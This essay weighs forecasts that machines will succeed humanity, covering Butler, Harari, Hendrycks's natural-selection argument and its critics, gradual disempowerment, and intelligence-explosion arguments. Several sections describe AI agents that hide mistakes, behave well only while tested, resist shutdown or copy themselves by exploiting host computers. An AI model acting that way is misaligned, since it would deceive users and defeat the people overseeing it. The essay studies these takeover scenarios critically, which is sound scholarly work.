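# Whether forecasts of a machine-based successor to humanity deserve serious treatment

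## What is being forecast, and what it means to take it seriously

A machine-based successor to humanity would be a machine, or a population of machines, that replaces human beings as the dominant kind of agent on Earth. Writers have forecast such a successor for more than 160 years, at first in newspapers and satire, then in science fiction, and since the 1980s in popular books by roboticists, inventors and historians. Recent versions usually add that artificial intelligence (AI) will replace people in their work and decisions, and that algorithms will monitor human behaviour. Whether these are credible forecasts or speculation depends on what each asserts, but the forecasters have not agreed on that, and the earliest of them changed his mind after about two years.

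### Four forecasters

In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". It was by Samuel Butler, who had recently read Darwin's *Origin of Species* and would later write the satirical novel *Erewhon*. Butler asked what would succeed humans as the dominant creature on earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that machinery had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of its day, far faster than animals or plants had ever changed. In his view, usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for organisms. Engineers were also giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would one day be to machines what intellect is to humans.

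Butler expected people to survive and live among machines much as horses and dogs live among people, probably in more comfort than before, because the machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He gave no date and called the outcome "simply a question of time". Then he demanded the immediate destruction of every machine, adding that if this was no longer possible, human servitude had already begun.

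In July 1865 Butler published the opposite view in the same newspaper, in a letter titled "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, a drunken night's study). Both letters are in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his New Zealand writings. In the second, he called it a mistake to treat machines as living things and to expect their triumph. He described tools as extra limbs. A man's pocket-book holds part of his memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view humanity has no successor; people change by adding parts to themselves, and the rich change the most because they can afford more parts. The letter opens with a confession about late-night whisky, but Butler told a correspondent that he had written it on tea and deliberated over almost every sentence, so its joking manner doesn't prove that he meant nothing by it.

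*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea's later history. Butler changed position again in *Erewhon* (1872), fearing that machines were evolving as parasites on the people who built them. Novelists and magazine writers, including Karel Čapek, then took up self-reproducing machines. Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot".

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the idea from fiction into a dated technical forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988) he expected robots of human-level intelligence to be common within fifty years, called them humanity's offspring, and described an operation in which a robot surgeon would transfer a human mind into a computer piece by piece. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, ending with human and machine intelligence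 merged. Volunteers later judged a little under half of his 2009 predictions correct.

Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, brought all three forecasts together for the widest public. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he argues that, with famine, plague and war in decline, humanity will probably aim next at immortality, happiness and divinity. He presented the rest of the argument in a 2017 talk, also called *Homo Deus*, at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. He thought it "very likely" that *Homo sapiens* as we know it will disappear within a century or two, because people will upgrade themselves into something else. He also said that AI may push hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, out of the job market and leave a "useless class", and that authority may pass from human feelings to algorithms that, given enough bodily data, know people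 better than they know themselves.

Harari says he is raising these scenarios, not predicting them. Michael Shermer's *More Than Human*, in The American Scholar, quotes the book's instruction to read its scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies". A review from Foresight International cites a similar line, in which Harari calls his predictions an attempt to discuss present-day dilemmas. In the talk, he said, "What I've outlined in this talk are not forecasts."

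Harari's wording is less careful than his disclaimers. The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Homo Deus* (2017), quotes passages in which Harari rules out extermination by a robot revolt, calls a step-by-step merger with robots and computers likely, and states flatly that *Homo sapiens* will disappear once technology can re-engineer minds. The Publishers Weekly reviewer noticed the same mismatch and found a strong case for one very specific outcome behind the talk of possibilities. Harari is more guarded about jobs. In the extract from the book that TED published, he writes that we "might" see a useless class. When a questioner at the Carnegie Council asked him about the future of Israel, the prediction he offered to stand behind was that AI will fundamentally change the job market this century, which was one of his vaguest statements at the event. The fair course is to hold him to the sentences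 that contain "likely" or "will" and to read the others as scenarios.

### Three claims that can come apart

The successor claim is that machines will take humanity's place as the dominant kind of agent on Earth, whether or not humans survive. The replacement claim is that AI will take over the work humans now do and the decisions they now make. The monitoring claim is that algorithms will watch, predict and steer most human behaviour.

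The replacement claim in its full form presupposes strong AI, which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher John Searle used the same term in 1980 for the belief that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The forecasts concern only performance, and a machine could perform this well without having a mind.

Any one of the claims can be true while the other two are false. Harari imagines a dictatorship that fits every citizen with a biometric bracelet and reads each person's blood pressure in front of the leader's portrait. The monitoring claim is true of that country, but a human still rules it, and only the informers have lost their jobs. Or suppose that AI does nearly all paid work, a government taxes the companies that own it and pays everybody an income, as Harari expects the Swedes would manage to do, and the law forbids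 surveillance. The replacement claim is then true, but there is no successor or general monitoring. In Butler's letter of 1863, only the successor claim is true. Machines hold supremacy, but more and more people toil to tend them, so human labour is in greater demand than ever, and nobody needs to watch the labourers.

The line between replacement and succession is less sharp than these cases suggest, because "work and decisions" ranges from driving a taxi to deciding what a country should aim at. People can remain in charge if AI takes over driving and bookkeeping, but if it also takes over the choice of goals, the replacement claim becomes nearly the same as the successor claim.

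Harari connects the three with a causal story. Algorithms gather data about a person, the person finds that their advice beats instinct, and authority moves by degrees. In a passage that Hanson quotes, the algorithms begin as oracles, may turn into agents and finally into sovereigns. Hanson's reply is that all-knowing algorithms might indeed rule, but that the condition is a very big "if". The logic of probability supports his caution. All three claims together can be no more probable than the least probable of them:

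P(succession and replacement and monitoring) ≤ the smallest of the three separate probabilities.

Strong evidence of monitoring therefore does nothing for the successor claim unless something also supports the link between them.

### The forms succession could take

Forecasters who agree that machines will succeed humanity often have different events in mind.

One is extinction, in which humans die out and machines remain. The machines need not cause the extinction. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), which Taylor and Dorin summarise, invaders from another solar system end the human race. A machine designed by earlier machines then drives the invaders off and remains as the only surviving species on Earth. If the human race died out and left no working machines, nothing would have succeeded it.

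Another possible outcome is that humanity survives but loses control, as in Butler's picture of man as a domestic animal. Later writers use "disempowerment" for any lasting loss of humanity's control over its own future, with or without extinction. Disempowered people might be comfortable, as Butler thought they would be. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), a machine feeds and houses people underground until its repair system fails.

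Kurzweil and Harari favour the merger form of the forecast, an early version of which appears in Butler's letter about extra limbs. Merger fits the successor claim awkwardly. If people add machine parts to themselves until the original body hardly matters, one observer may say that machines have replaced humanity and another that humanity has changed its equipment, and no measurement would settle the disagreement. Harari also lists biological engineering among his routes to an upgraded human. A genetically altered human is not a machine, so if *Homo sapiens* disappeared by that route, the successor claim would be false.

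The last form is descent through uploaded minds. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, and the copies would multiply and come to dominate. Moravec described one version. Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of such emulations, criticises Harari for leaving them out. The omission matters because emulations would be a different kind of successor. Harari doubts that computers will become humanlike or conscious any time soon, but Hanson argues that emulations may well be conscious and keep many human values, at least for an important period, though he expects most to live at the edge of subsistence.

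The distinctions affect what counts as evidence. Progress in brain scanning makes uploading more plausible but provides almost no evidence about whether people will lose control to software not copied from a brain.

### Forecasting succession and wanting it

A forecast that machines will succeed humanity is a claim about what will happen, whereas successionism, the view that AI's replacement of humanity would be good or should be welcomed, is a value judgement. A person can hold either without the other. Moravec forecast succession and looked forward to it. Butler forecast it in 1863 and called for war to prevent it, even though he had just described the machines as morally superior to people, free of envy, greed and guilt. Harari describes, without endorsing, a "data religion" whose followers think humans should pass the torch to new kinds of entities.

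Hanson complains that futurists, including Harari, rush to discuss values before working out which scenarios are likely. He is right that likelihood should come first, but values also affect likelihood, because what people want affects what they build. Harari hopes that discussing his predictions will lead people to prove them wrong. If such a prediction fails, the forecaster was not necessarily mistaken, but he can claim success only if he shows that his warning changed the outcome.

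### Types of prediction and the methods behind them

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who were interested in why AI predictions had fared so badly, made the best-known attempt to sort such forecasts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They count as a prediction any falsifiable statement about future AI, meaning one that should lead believers to expect to see something different from what disbelievers expect. They distinguish four types, with examples from the literature.

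| Type | What the forecaster asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | A milestone will arrive, usually by a date | By 2000 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation |
| Scenarios | If certain conditions hold, a certain outcome will follow | If someone builds human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow |
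| Plans | If someone carries out this plan, it will reach its goal | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI |
| Issues and metastatements | An approach has a certain problem, or AI in general has a certain property | AI is impossible without a new understanding of knowledge |

Armstrong and colleagues also list six methods people use to make predictions. A causal model starts from facts about a situation and works out the result from known causes. A non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining it, as when people project Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Someone who takes the outside view expects a case to go the way similar cases went. Philosophical arguments reason from concepts and are often meant to show that something is impossible. Expert judgement uses a specialist's feel for the field to fill gaps in an argument.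 Non-expert judgement fills such gaps without that expertise, and Armstrong and colleagues count historians, authors, chief executives and even physicists as non-experts on AI. Most forecasters mix several methods, and many do not say which they are using.

Butler's claim that machines will hold supremacy over the world is an outcome prediction without a date. He extrapolates from the faster pace of mechanical change, and he takes the outside view when he expects a mechanical kingdom to follow the animal kingdom as the animal kingdom followed the vegetable. His argument is also partly causal, because he names human choice as the force that shapes machines. All of this rests on non-expert judgement, since Butler admitted that he knew too little about either natural history or machinery to classify machines properly.

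Kurzweil's claim that humans and machines will have merged by 2099 is a timeline prediction. To support his dates, he grouped the evolution of life, the growth of technology and the progress of computing under one "Law of Accelerating Returns". Armstrong and colleagues reject the law in that general form, because accidents such as meteor impacts or a worse plague in medieval Europe could easily have shifted the dates it is meant to explain. They find the narrower projection of computing trends much better supported. The merger claim therefore has good support for its hardware predictions, but relies on Kurzweil's own judgement for the long progression from fast hardware to merged minds.

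Harari's claim about authority is a scenario. He argues that if an algorithm chooses better than the average person, people will let it make their choices, including whom to date and how to vote. He supports this with a small causal model drawn from navigation apps, in which drivers follow instinct into a traffic jam, follow the app out of one, and stop consulting instinct. The rest is again non-expert judgement, which doesn't make the claim false. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an outsider can build a good model, but they give him no credit for authority when a step in the argument is weak.

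How a prediction can be proved wrong depends on its type. Kurzweil's claim about merger will be false if 2099 passes without it. Butler's prediction has no deadline, so a defender can always ask for more time. Harari's claim about authority can be tested now, but only in areas of life where algorithms already choose better than people do.

### Serious treatment, and five tests

To take a forecast seriously can mean believing it, giving it a probability, or preparing for it. Butler asked for all three when he wrote that no truly philosophic mind could doubt the outcome and that everyone should act at once. Harari asks only that people take certain possibilities into account while there is still time to choose among them. His request is reasonable in form, since people can prepare for something without believing it will happen, as a householder insures against fire without expecting one. People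 can also be sure of something, such as the eventual death of the Sun, and sensibly do nothing about it. Giving a probability lies between belief and preparation, and it requires more precision than either, because the forecaster must first say what would count as the event happening.

In 1863, before Butler's letter on machines appeared, his newspaper printed a useful distinction between speculation and theory. It came from a correspondent signing himself "A. M.", in a quarrel over Darwin that *Canterbury Pieces* preserves. He compared a speculation to the glimpse a man gets from a height of a distant object he cannot make out. A theorist has kept looking until he is clear about what the object is. Five questions help to tell how far a forecaster has moved from speculation towards theory.

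1. Has the forecaster stated something that observation could show to be false? Where the original is too vague, Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable falsifiable version, which will usually be weaker. Butler's "question of time" is uncheckable as it stands. But he also wrote that machines depend on people for their reproduction, and whether machinery can build and maintain machinery without human labour is something that engineers can find out.

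2. Is there a mechanism, a chain of steps from the present to the predicted outcome? Butler had one, with a gap at the point where machines begin to reproduce without help. Hanson says that Harari offers no argument at all for his claim that humans will probably merge with machines, and a critic then has nothing to examine except the word "likely".

3. Does anything observable today bear on the forecast? Nobody can run experiments on a machine that does not exist. A forecaster can still name nearer signs that should appear along the way, and Kurzweil deserves credit for doing so.

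4. How well has the method worked before? The question covers the method as well as the person, since a lucky forecaster may have used a bad one. Armstrong and colleagues draw on research into expert judgement, which finds that experts do well when they get quick feedback on their errors and poorly when they do not. Forecasters of AI get very little.

5. Would anyone decide differently if the forecast were true? A government that expects mass unemployment can change its schools and its taxes. Butler's letter ends with a case in which the answer is no: if people can no longer do without their machines, he has told them only that they are already servants.

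## The argument from competition and natural selection

Butler wrote that human choice shapes machines. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described how machines could evolve without it. In a paper for a Cambridge debating club, which Taylor and Dorin quote, he imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with small accidental differences. The copies best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and stay active longest, so natural selection would operate among machines. The present-day argument requires only that people and companies copy some AI systems more than others, not that machines build machines.

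### The conditions for selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest statement of this argument. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future to them.

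For the first premise he uses a test from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold. The first is variation among individuals. Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt their systems to suit. The second is retention, meaning that later individuals resemble earlier ones. This doesn't require reproduction, since even developers who train a model from scratch reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked last time. The third is differential fitness, meaning that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks gives the example of web browser users abandoning Internet Explorer for Chrome, after which Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

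AI systems meet these conditions, but so do many other things. Hendrycks's own examples include languages, musical genres and car designs, which nobody expects to replace humanity. He replies that car designs are not agents, and that most other evolving things cannot exist without people. The danger therefore comes from combining selection with agency, and the argument depends mostly on its second premise.

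Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense. To show how AI agents might become selfish, he imagines companies giving their agents different rules. Some tell the agent not to break the law, and less scrupulous ones tell it not to get caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can and can also profit from breaking the law, so it tends to earn more and other companies copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off will likewise outlast one that is easy to switch off.

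Natural selection also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks explains why he doesn't expect it to help people here. Animals return favours, but people will have few favours to offer once AI systems far surpass them. Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't, but a group made up only of AIs may do better than a mixed one. Animals also help their relatives, which biologists explain by Hamilton's rule: a gene for helping spreads when rB > C, where r is the relatedness of the two animals, B the benefit to the one that receives help and C the cost to the helper. Between people and AI systems r is close to zero, so almost any cost is too high. (Hendrycks words the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the right one.)

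Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless counts as selfish, even if it has no idea what a human is. This definition makes it easy to accept that selection produces selfishness, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming, because a labour-saving machine such as a dishwasher would count as selfish too. To argue that humans would lose control, Hendrycks needs selection to produce the narrower traits of deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, and his historical evidence doesn't show that it does. He points out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas its successors learn for themselves in ways their makers only partly understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that they selected for deception.

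### How fast a trait could spread

Suppose that 1% of deployed AI systems have some trait, such as a tendency to hide mistakes from users, and that these systems leave 10% more copies per generation than the others. A generation here is one round of replacement, in which users drop some systems and adopt new ones. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. The trait reaches half of all systems when the ratio reaches 1:

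1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations.

The trait would look unimportant for much of that time, since only about 9% of systems would have it after 24 generations. It would take another 48 generations after the halfway point to reach 99%.

Hendrycks rests his general case on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next without mentioning genes. In its usual form it is

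Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄.

In the equation, z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies the individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its copies. The covariance term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures changes introduced by copying. In the example, z is 1 for systems with the trait and 0 for the rest. The copying term is zero because the example assumes perfect copies. The selection term in the first generation is 0.00099 ÷ 1.001, so the share of systems with the trait rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

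Developers mostly affect the copying term. If retraining each new generation removes the trait from one copy in ten, a system with the trait leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 successors that still have it, while a system without it leaves 1. The trait then becomes less common, even though users still prefer the systems that have it.

The figure of 48 generations assumes that the advantage stays at 10%, that copies are faithful, that all systems compete in one market and that nobody responds to the trait as it spreads. With an advantage of 1%, the spread would take about 462 generations. The calculation also doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. 48 generations take 48 years if users replace their systems once a year, but two days if agents copy and revise one another every hour. Hendrycks expects generations to become very short, but that assumes agents already produce their successors with little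 human involvement.

### People as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on animal breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce. They accept that AI systems satisfy Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have often killed dogs that bit people, or prevented them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Biologists have good reasons to expect selfishness from blind selection, in which no one chooses the survivors. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes selection in the broad sense, then draws conclusions that follow only from the blind kind.

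Boudry and Friederich add that AI development fits Darwin's theory poorly in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, so lines of descent mix, and engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch instead of making small changes. Developers also decide which models to train and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. They don't claim that domestication makes AI safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal software.

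Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix. He argues that a company that must adopt the most profitable agent or go bankrupt has little choice, so competition determines which agent is adopted, even if a manager makes the formal decision. He also argues that selecting against selfishness can fail, because an agent that understands the test can behave well until it is over.

Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument may be circular. This charge is weak because selection never creates the variants it works on, and a flaw in training could produce a deceptive agent just as a mutation produces a new gene. They argue more persuasively that, for selection to explain the outcome, deceptive agents would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations, and the designers would have to fail each time to correct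 them.

The dispute resumed in 2026. *Evolvable AI* is by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist known for his work on the major transitions in evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The three fear that AI is moving from the first towards the second. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections to his paper.

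They object that nobody controls the breeding of models whose parameters anyone can download, since users, hobbyists and criminals each select for what they want. Boudry replies that most domestication also had no central plan. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners bred animals in different directions, and he argues that such variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere. He adds that if a criminal breeds software for attack, the harm comes from the criminal's purposes. He is right about where the purposes come from, and this counts against the successor claim, because an addictive or malicious product can harm people without seeking power for itself.

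Müller and his co-authors also object that farmers bred cows for milk, not for the ability to outwit farmers, whereas developers select AI systems for the abilities on which human control depends. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example is limited, because a chess program can act only on the board, while an AI agent with access to files, money and other computers has many more ways to interfere with the people supervising it. But this difference does not refute Boudry's underlying claim that ability and the desire to dominate are separate traits, and that selecting for one need not produce the other.

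Two computer experiments show how much the scenarios differ. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves inside a closed computer and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared, followed by parasites of parasites. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents that write code produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry notes that two tests devised by people, SWE-bench and Polyglot, largely determine which agents reproduce, so the system is still a breeding programme, although it is fast and looks closer to open evolution.

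Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even a breeding programme can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and will miss rare failures. Simple arithmetic supports them. If a system fails disastrously once in a million runs, a tester who runs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, while a company that runs it a million times a day should expect about one failure a day. They also cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They accept that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. A population would evolve only if the copies kept running, differed from one another and passed on their differences.

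Boudry thinks it plausible that self-copying AI will eventually escape, by accident or by design. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a note he admits that humans are an exception, since they drove several large animals to extinction. This is a problem for his argument because the forecast also concerns a competitor more intelligent than its prey. Boudry answers that escaped AIs would face well-behaved AIs as well as people, but this helps only if the well-behaved ones are at least as capable.

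### Law as part of the environment

Fitness depends on the environment, which for any commercial product includes the law. In the worked example, if inspectors find and withdraw a fixed share of the systems with the harmful trait in each generation, they need to catch only one in eleven to cancel its 10% advantage. If they catch one in twenty, the trait still spreads, but it takes about 104 generations instead of 48 to reach half the systems.

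The calculation treats all offending systems as equally easy to catch. In practice, inspectors will catch the conspicuous ones and miss those that are harder to detect. Müller and his co-authors compare this with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they therefore call for central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". No government has achieved such control over anything as easy to copy as software. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot enforce the line between breeding and open evolution until somebody defines it in measurable terms.

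Hendrycks proposes regulation and accepts that enough international coordination could stop the competition his argument depends on. His claim is therefore that harmful traits will spread if competition stays intense and rules stay weak. The prediction that people will fail to agree on rules is a political one, and evolutionary theory provides no evidence for it.

### From competition among machines to the displacement of people

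Selfish machines could outcompete obedient ones without displacing people. Selection within a population determines which of its members become common. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer, for example, but not the people who use browsers. One population can displace another only if both need and compete for the same thing and the losing side has no protected supply of it.

Hendrycks fills the gap with automation, arguing that AI agents compete with people for jobs and decision-making power, and will win because they will be cheaper and faster. But people can lose their jobs without dying, and a company that hands its decisions to software can in principle take them back. Hendrycks also needs to explain why people would keep handing over control and why they would then be unable to recover it.

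In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) argues that humans might hand control to machines even if the machines aren't selfish. He doubts that natural selection acts strongly on AI systems, since they lack most of what normally drives it, such as a regular supply of new variation, large populations and generations that die. Earlier theorists had predicted that an advanced AI would protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these things help with almost any goal. Estep observes that AI companies already do all of this for their systems by guarding the models against theft, improving them, and buying chips and electricity for them. The companies do it for ordinary commercial reasons, and they also gradually let the systems make more of the decisions.

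Estep recommends that humans and AI continue to merge as a safeguard. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, raises the related possibility that people and AI might become a single evolutionary individual, as separate organisms did when complex cells first evolved. Mutual dependence would protect both partners. In the best-known argument for a slow loss of control, the danger is that humans come to depend on AI while AI does not depend on them.

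### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, January 2025) argues that people could lose control of large social systems without any machine rebelling or any AI system having bad intentions. According to the paper, these systems serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to run them, which gives even people without a vote some influence. If AI can replace people in almost every role, the systems will no longer need them, and voting and consumer choice will have to keep the systems serving people without that added influence.

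Companies need people as workers and as customers. Most families get their spending money from wages, and companies produce what those families will pay for. If AI does nearly all the work, wages make up a smaller share of total income, and more of the spending comes from the owners of AI and from companies buying from one another. Companies then produce more for those buyers, and might build more data centres and power stations and fewer homes without anybody having decided that this would be better.

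People create the ideas in a culture, pass them on and live with the results. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose them, although it can do enormous damage first, as the twentieth century showed. If AI systems write much of the news, tell the stories and keep people company, ideas can spread because they suit those systems or the companies that run them. Ideas would then depend less on leaving people alive and willing to repeat them, which would weaken an old check on harmful ones.

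States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd risks their refusal. If most tax comes from a few AI companies, and machines do the policing, the ruler depends less on the public. Oil states are a partial comparison. Political scientists have long argued that governments face less pressure to answer to their citizens when oil revenue leaves them little need to tax them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive the change if they are in place beforehand.

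Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process is hard to reverse because the three systems affect one another. People normally use one system to correct another. They vote for laws that restrain companies, or campaign in the press against a bad government. But if wealth shifts to AI companies, those companies can pay for lobbying and for the media that shape opinion. A public that has grown used to advice and companionship from AI may not object, and a government that depends on AI for revenue and defence has reasons to favour the companies further. A state that slows down also risks falling behind one that doesn't, so countries face the kind of competition that Hendrycks described among companies.

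Unlike the argument from natural selection among machines, this argument explains why a loss of control might last. It describes a scenario, however, and that scenario depends on a demanding condition, that AI can replace people in nearly all the roles that give them influence, including soldier, official and artist. If people remain necessary in enough of these roles, they keep their bargaining power. According to three objections, people would be safe even if AI could replace them this widely.

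### Comparative advantage

The oldest objection comes from the theory of trade. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The economics writer Noah Smith applied the idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argued that because computing power is limited, it will go to the tasks where AI's lead is greatest, and people will find well-paid work in the rest. His argument also counts against Hendrycks's claim that superior AIs would gain little from cooperating with people.

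Suppose an AI system on one rented server can write 100 letters or draw 100 logos in an hour, while a person can write 10 letters or draw 1 logo. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up one logo for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a logo. If they trade at half a logo per letter, the person can spend an hour writing 10 letters and swap them for 5 logos, instead of drawing 1. The AI's owner gets those 10 letters for 5 logos, instead of giving up 10 logos to have the AI write them. Both sides would still gain if the AI were a thousand times faster at both tasks.

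The theorem guarantees that the person does better by trading than by not trading. It says nothing about whether the person can live on the proceeds. No customer will pay a person more for 10 letters than the AI charges for them, so the hourly wage has a ceiling:

highest wage = rent of the server per hour × (letters a person writes per hour ÷ letters the AI writes per hour).

Suppose that food and shelter cost the person $3 for each hour worked.

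| Rent of the server per hour | Letters the AI writes per hour | Highest wage for a person who writes 10 | Enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 | $50.00 | Yes |
| $50 | 100 | $5.00 | Yes |
| $2 | 100 | $0.20 | No |
| $50 | 1,000 | $0.50 | No |

There are gains from trade in every row. In the last two, the person can still afford plenty of logos because AI has made them cheap, but he also needs food and housing. Those require land and energy, and if AI companies want the same land and energy, food and housing prices may stay high or rise.

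Smith in effect predicts that the world will stay in the upper rows, because computing power will remain scarce and valuable. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models a long run in which AI can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands in the model, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, which is the ceiling in the table, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Workers wouldn't necessarily be poor, since a tiny share of a vastly larger economy can still be a good wage, but their pay would depend on the price of computing and no longer on anything they could bargain over.

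The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in the early 1980s. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in about 1915 and roughly 3 million by 1960. Horses never lost their comparative advantage, since there was always some task at which their disadvantage relative to a tractor was smallest. But once a horse's work was worth less than its feed, farmers stopped breeding horses. The comparison shows that comparative advantage is not enough to protect anyone. It is much weaker as a forecast about people, because people can own property and vote.

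### Ownership and votes

If machines do all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and at present the owners are people. A family with an average share of a much richer economy would be better off than it is now, even with no wages. But most wealth belongs to a minority, so few families have an average share, and those who live on their wages would need gifts or public payments. If the minority stayed in charge, most of humanity would lose its influence to a few people, which would not be succession by machines.

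Owners could also lose ground through competition, by the same arithmetic as the trait in the worked example. Suppose two funds of equal size each earn 5% a year. One pays out 2% a year for its human owners to live on, and the other reinvests everything. After a century the reinvesting fund holds about 87% of their combined wealth. The human owners are richer, since their fund has grown about nineteenfold, but if influence depends on relative wealth, they have lost most of it to a fund that supports nobody. Such a fund could exist only if the law let assets accumulate without human beneficiaries, and the law could forbid that.

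Both the ownership objection and its answer therefore depend on the state, because property is a claim that courts and police enforce. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state which no longer needs its citizens may stop enforcing their claims, or that owners who leave every decision to AI will keep legal title to their companies without really directing them.

Voters could prevent this by taxing AI companies, paying everyone an income and reserving certain decisions for people. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, votes have had force partly because citizens could also strike, refuse to fight or withhold taxes, and opinions formed with the help of AI may not be independent of the companies that supply it. But people who do no work already receive a great deal from democratic governments. Pensioners cannot strike and do not serve in the army, yet politicians court them because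 they vote. This is good but not conclusive evidence that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, since pensioners live among millions of workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no democracy has yet had to run without those workers. The objection does not apply in countries where people cannot vote freely.

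## The argument from self-improving machines

The argument for gradual disempowerment starts with AI that can do almost everything people do, but it does not explain how anyone would build it. An older argument offers an explanation. AI research is intellectual work, so AI that becomes good enough at it could build better AI, which would then do the research better still. If these rounds followed one another quickly, people might face a machine far more capable than themselves within a few years, before markets or elections could respond.

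### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his conclusion that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

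Good's reasoning proves less than he claimed. His definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not that the improvement would be large or that the next one would come sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that there may be no intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of a necessary input. Good also started from an ultraintelligent machine without showing that anyone would build one.

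The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument step by step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that human-level AI is possible because brains are physical systems and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. If engineers reach that level by a method they can extend, such as better learning algorithms, they will soon go beyond it. His next step, to superintelligence, relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He allowed that a war, or a decision not to build such systems, could stop the process at any stage. He listed extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration as possible outcomes for people, and did not conclude that machines would displace them.

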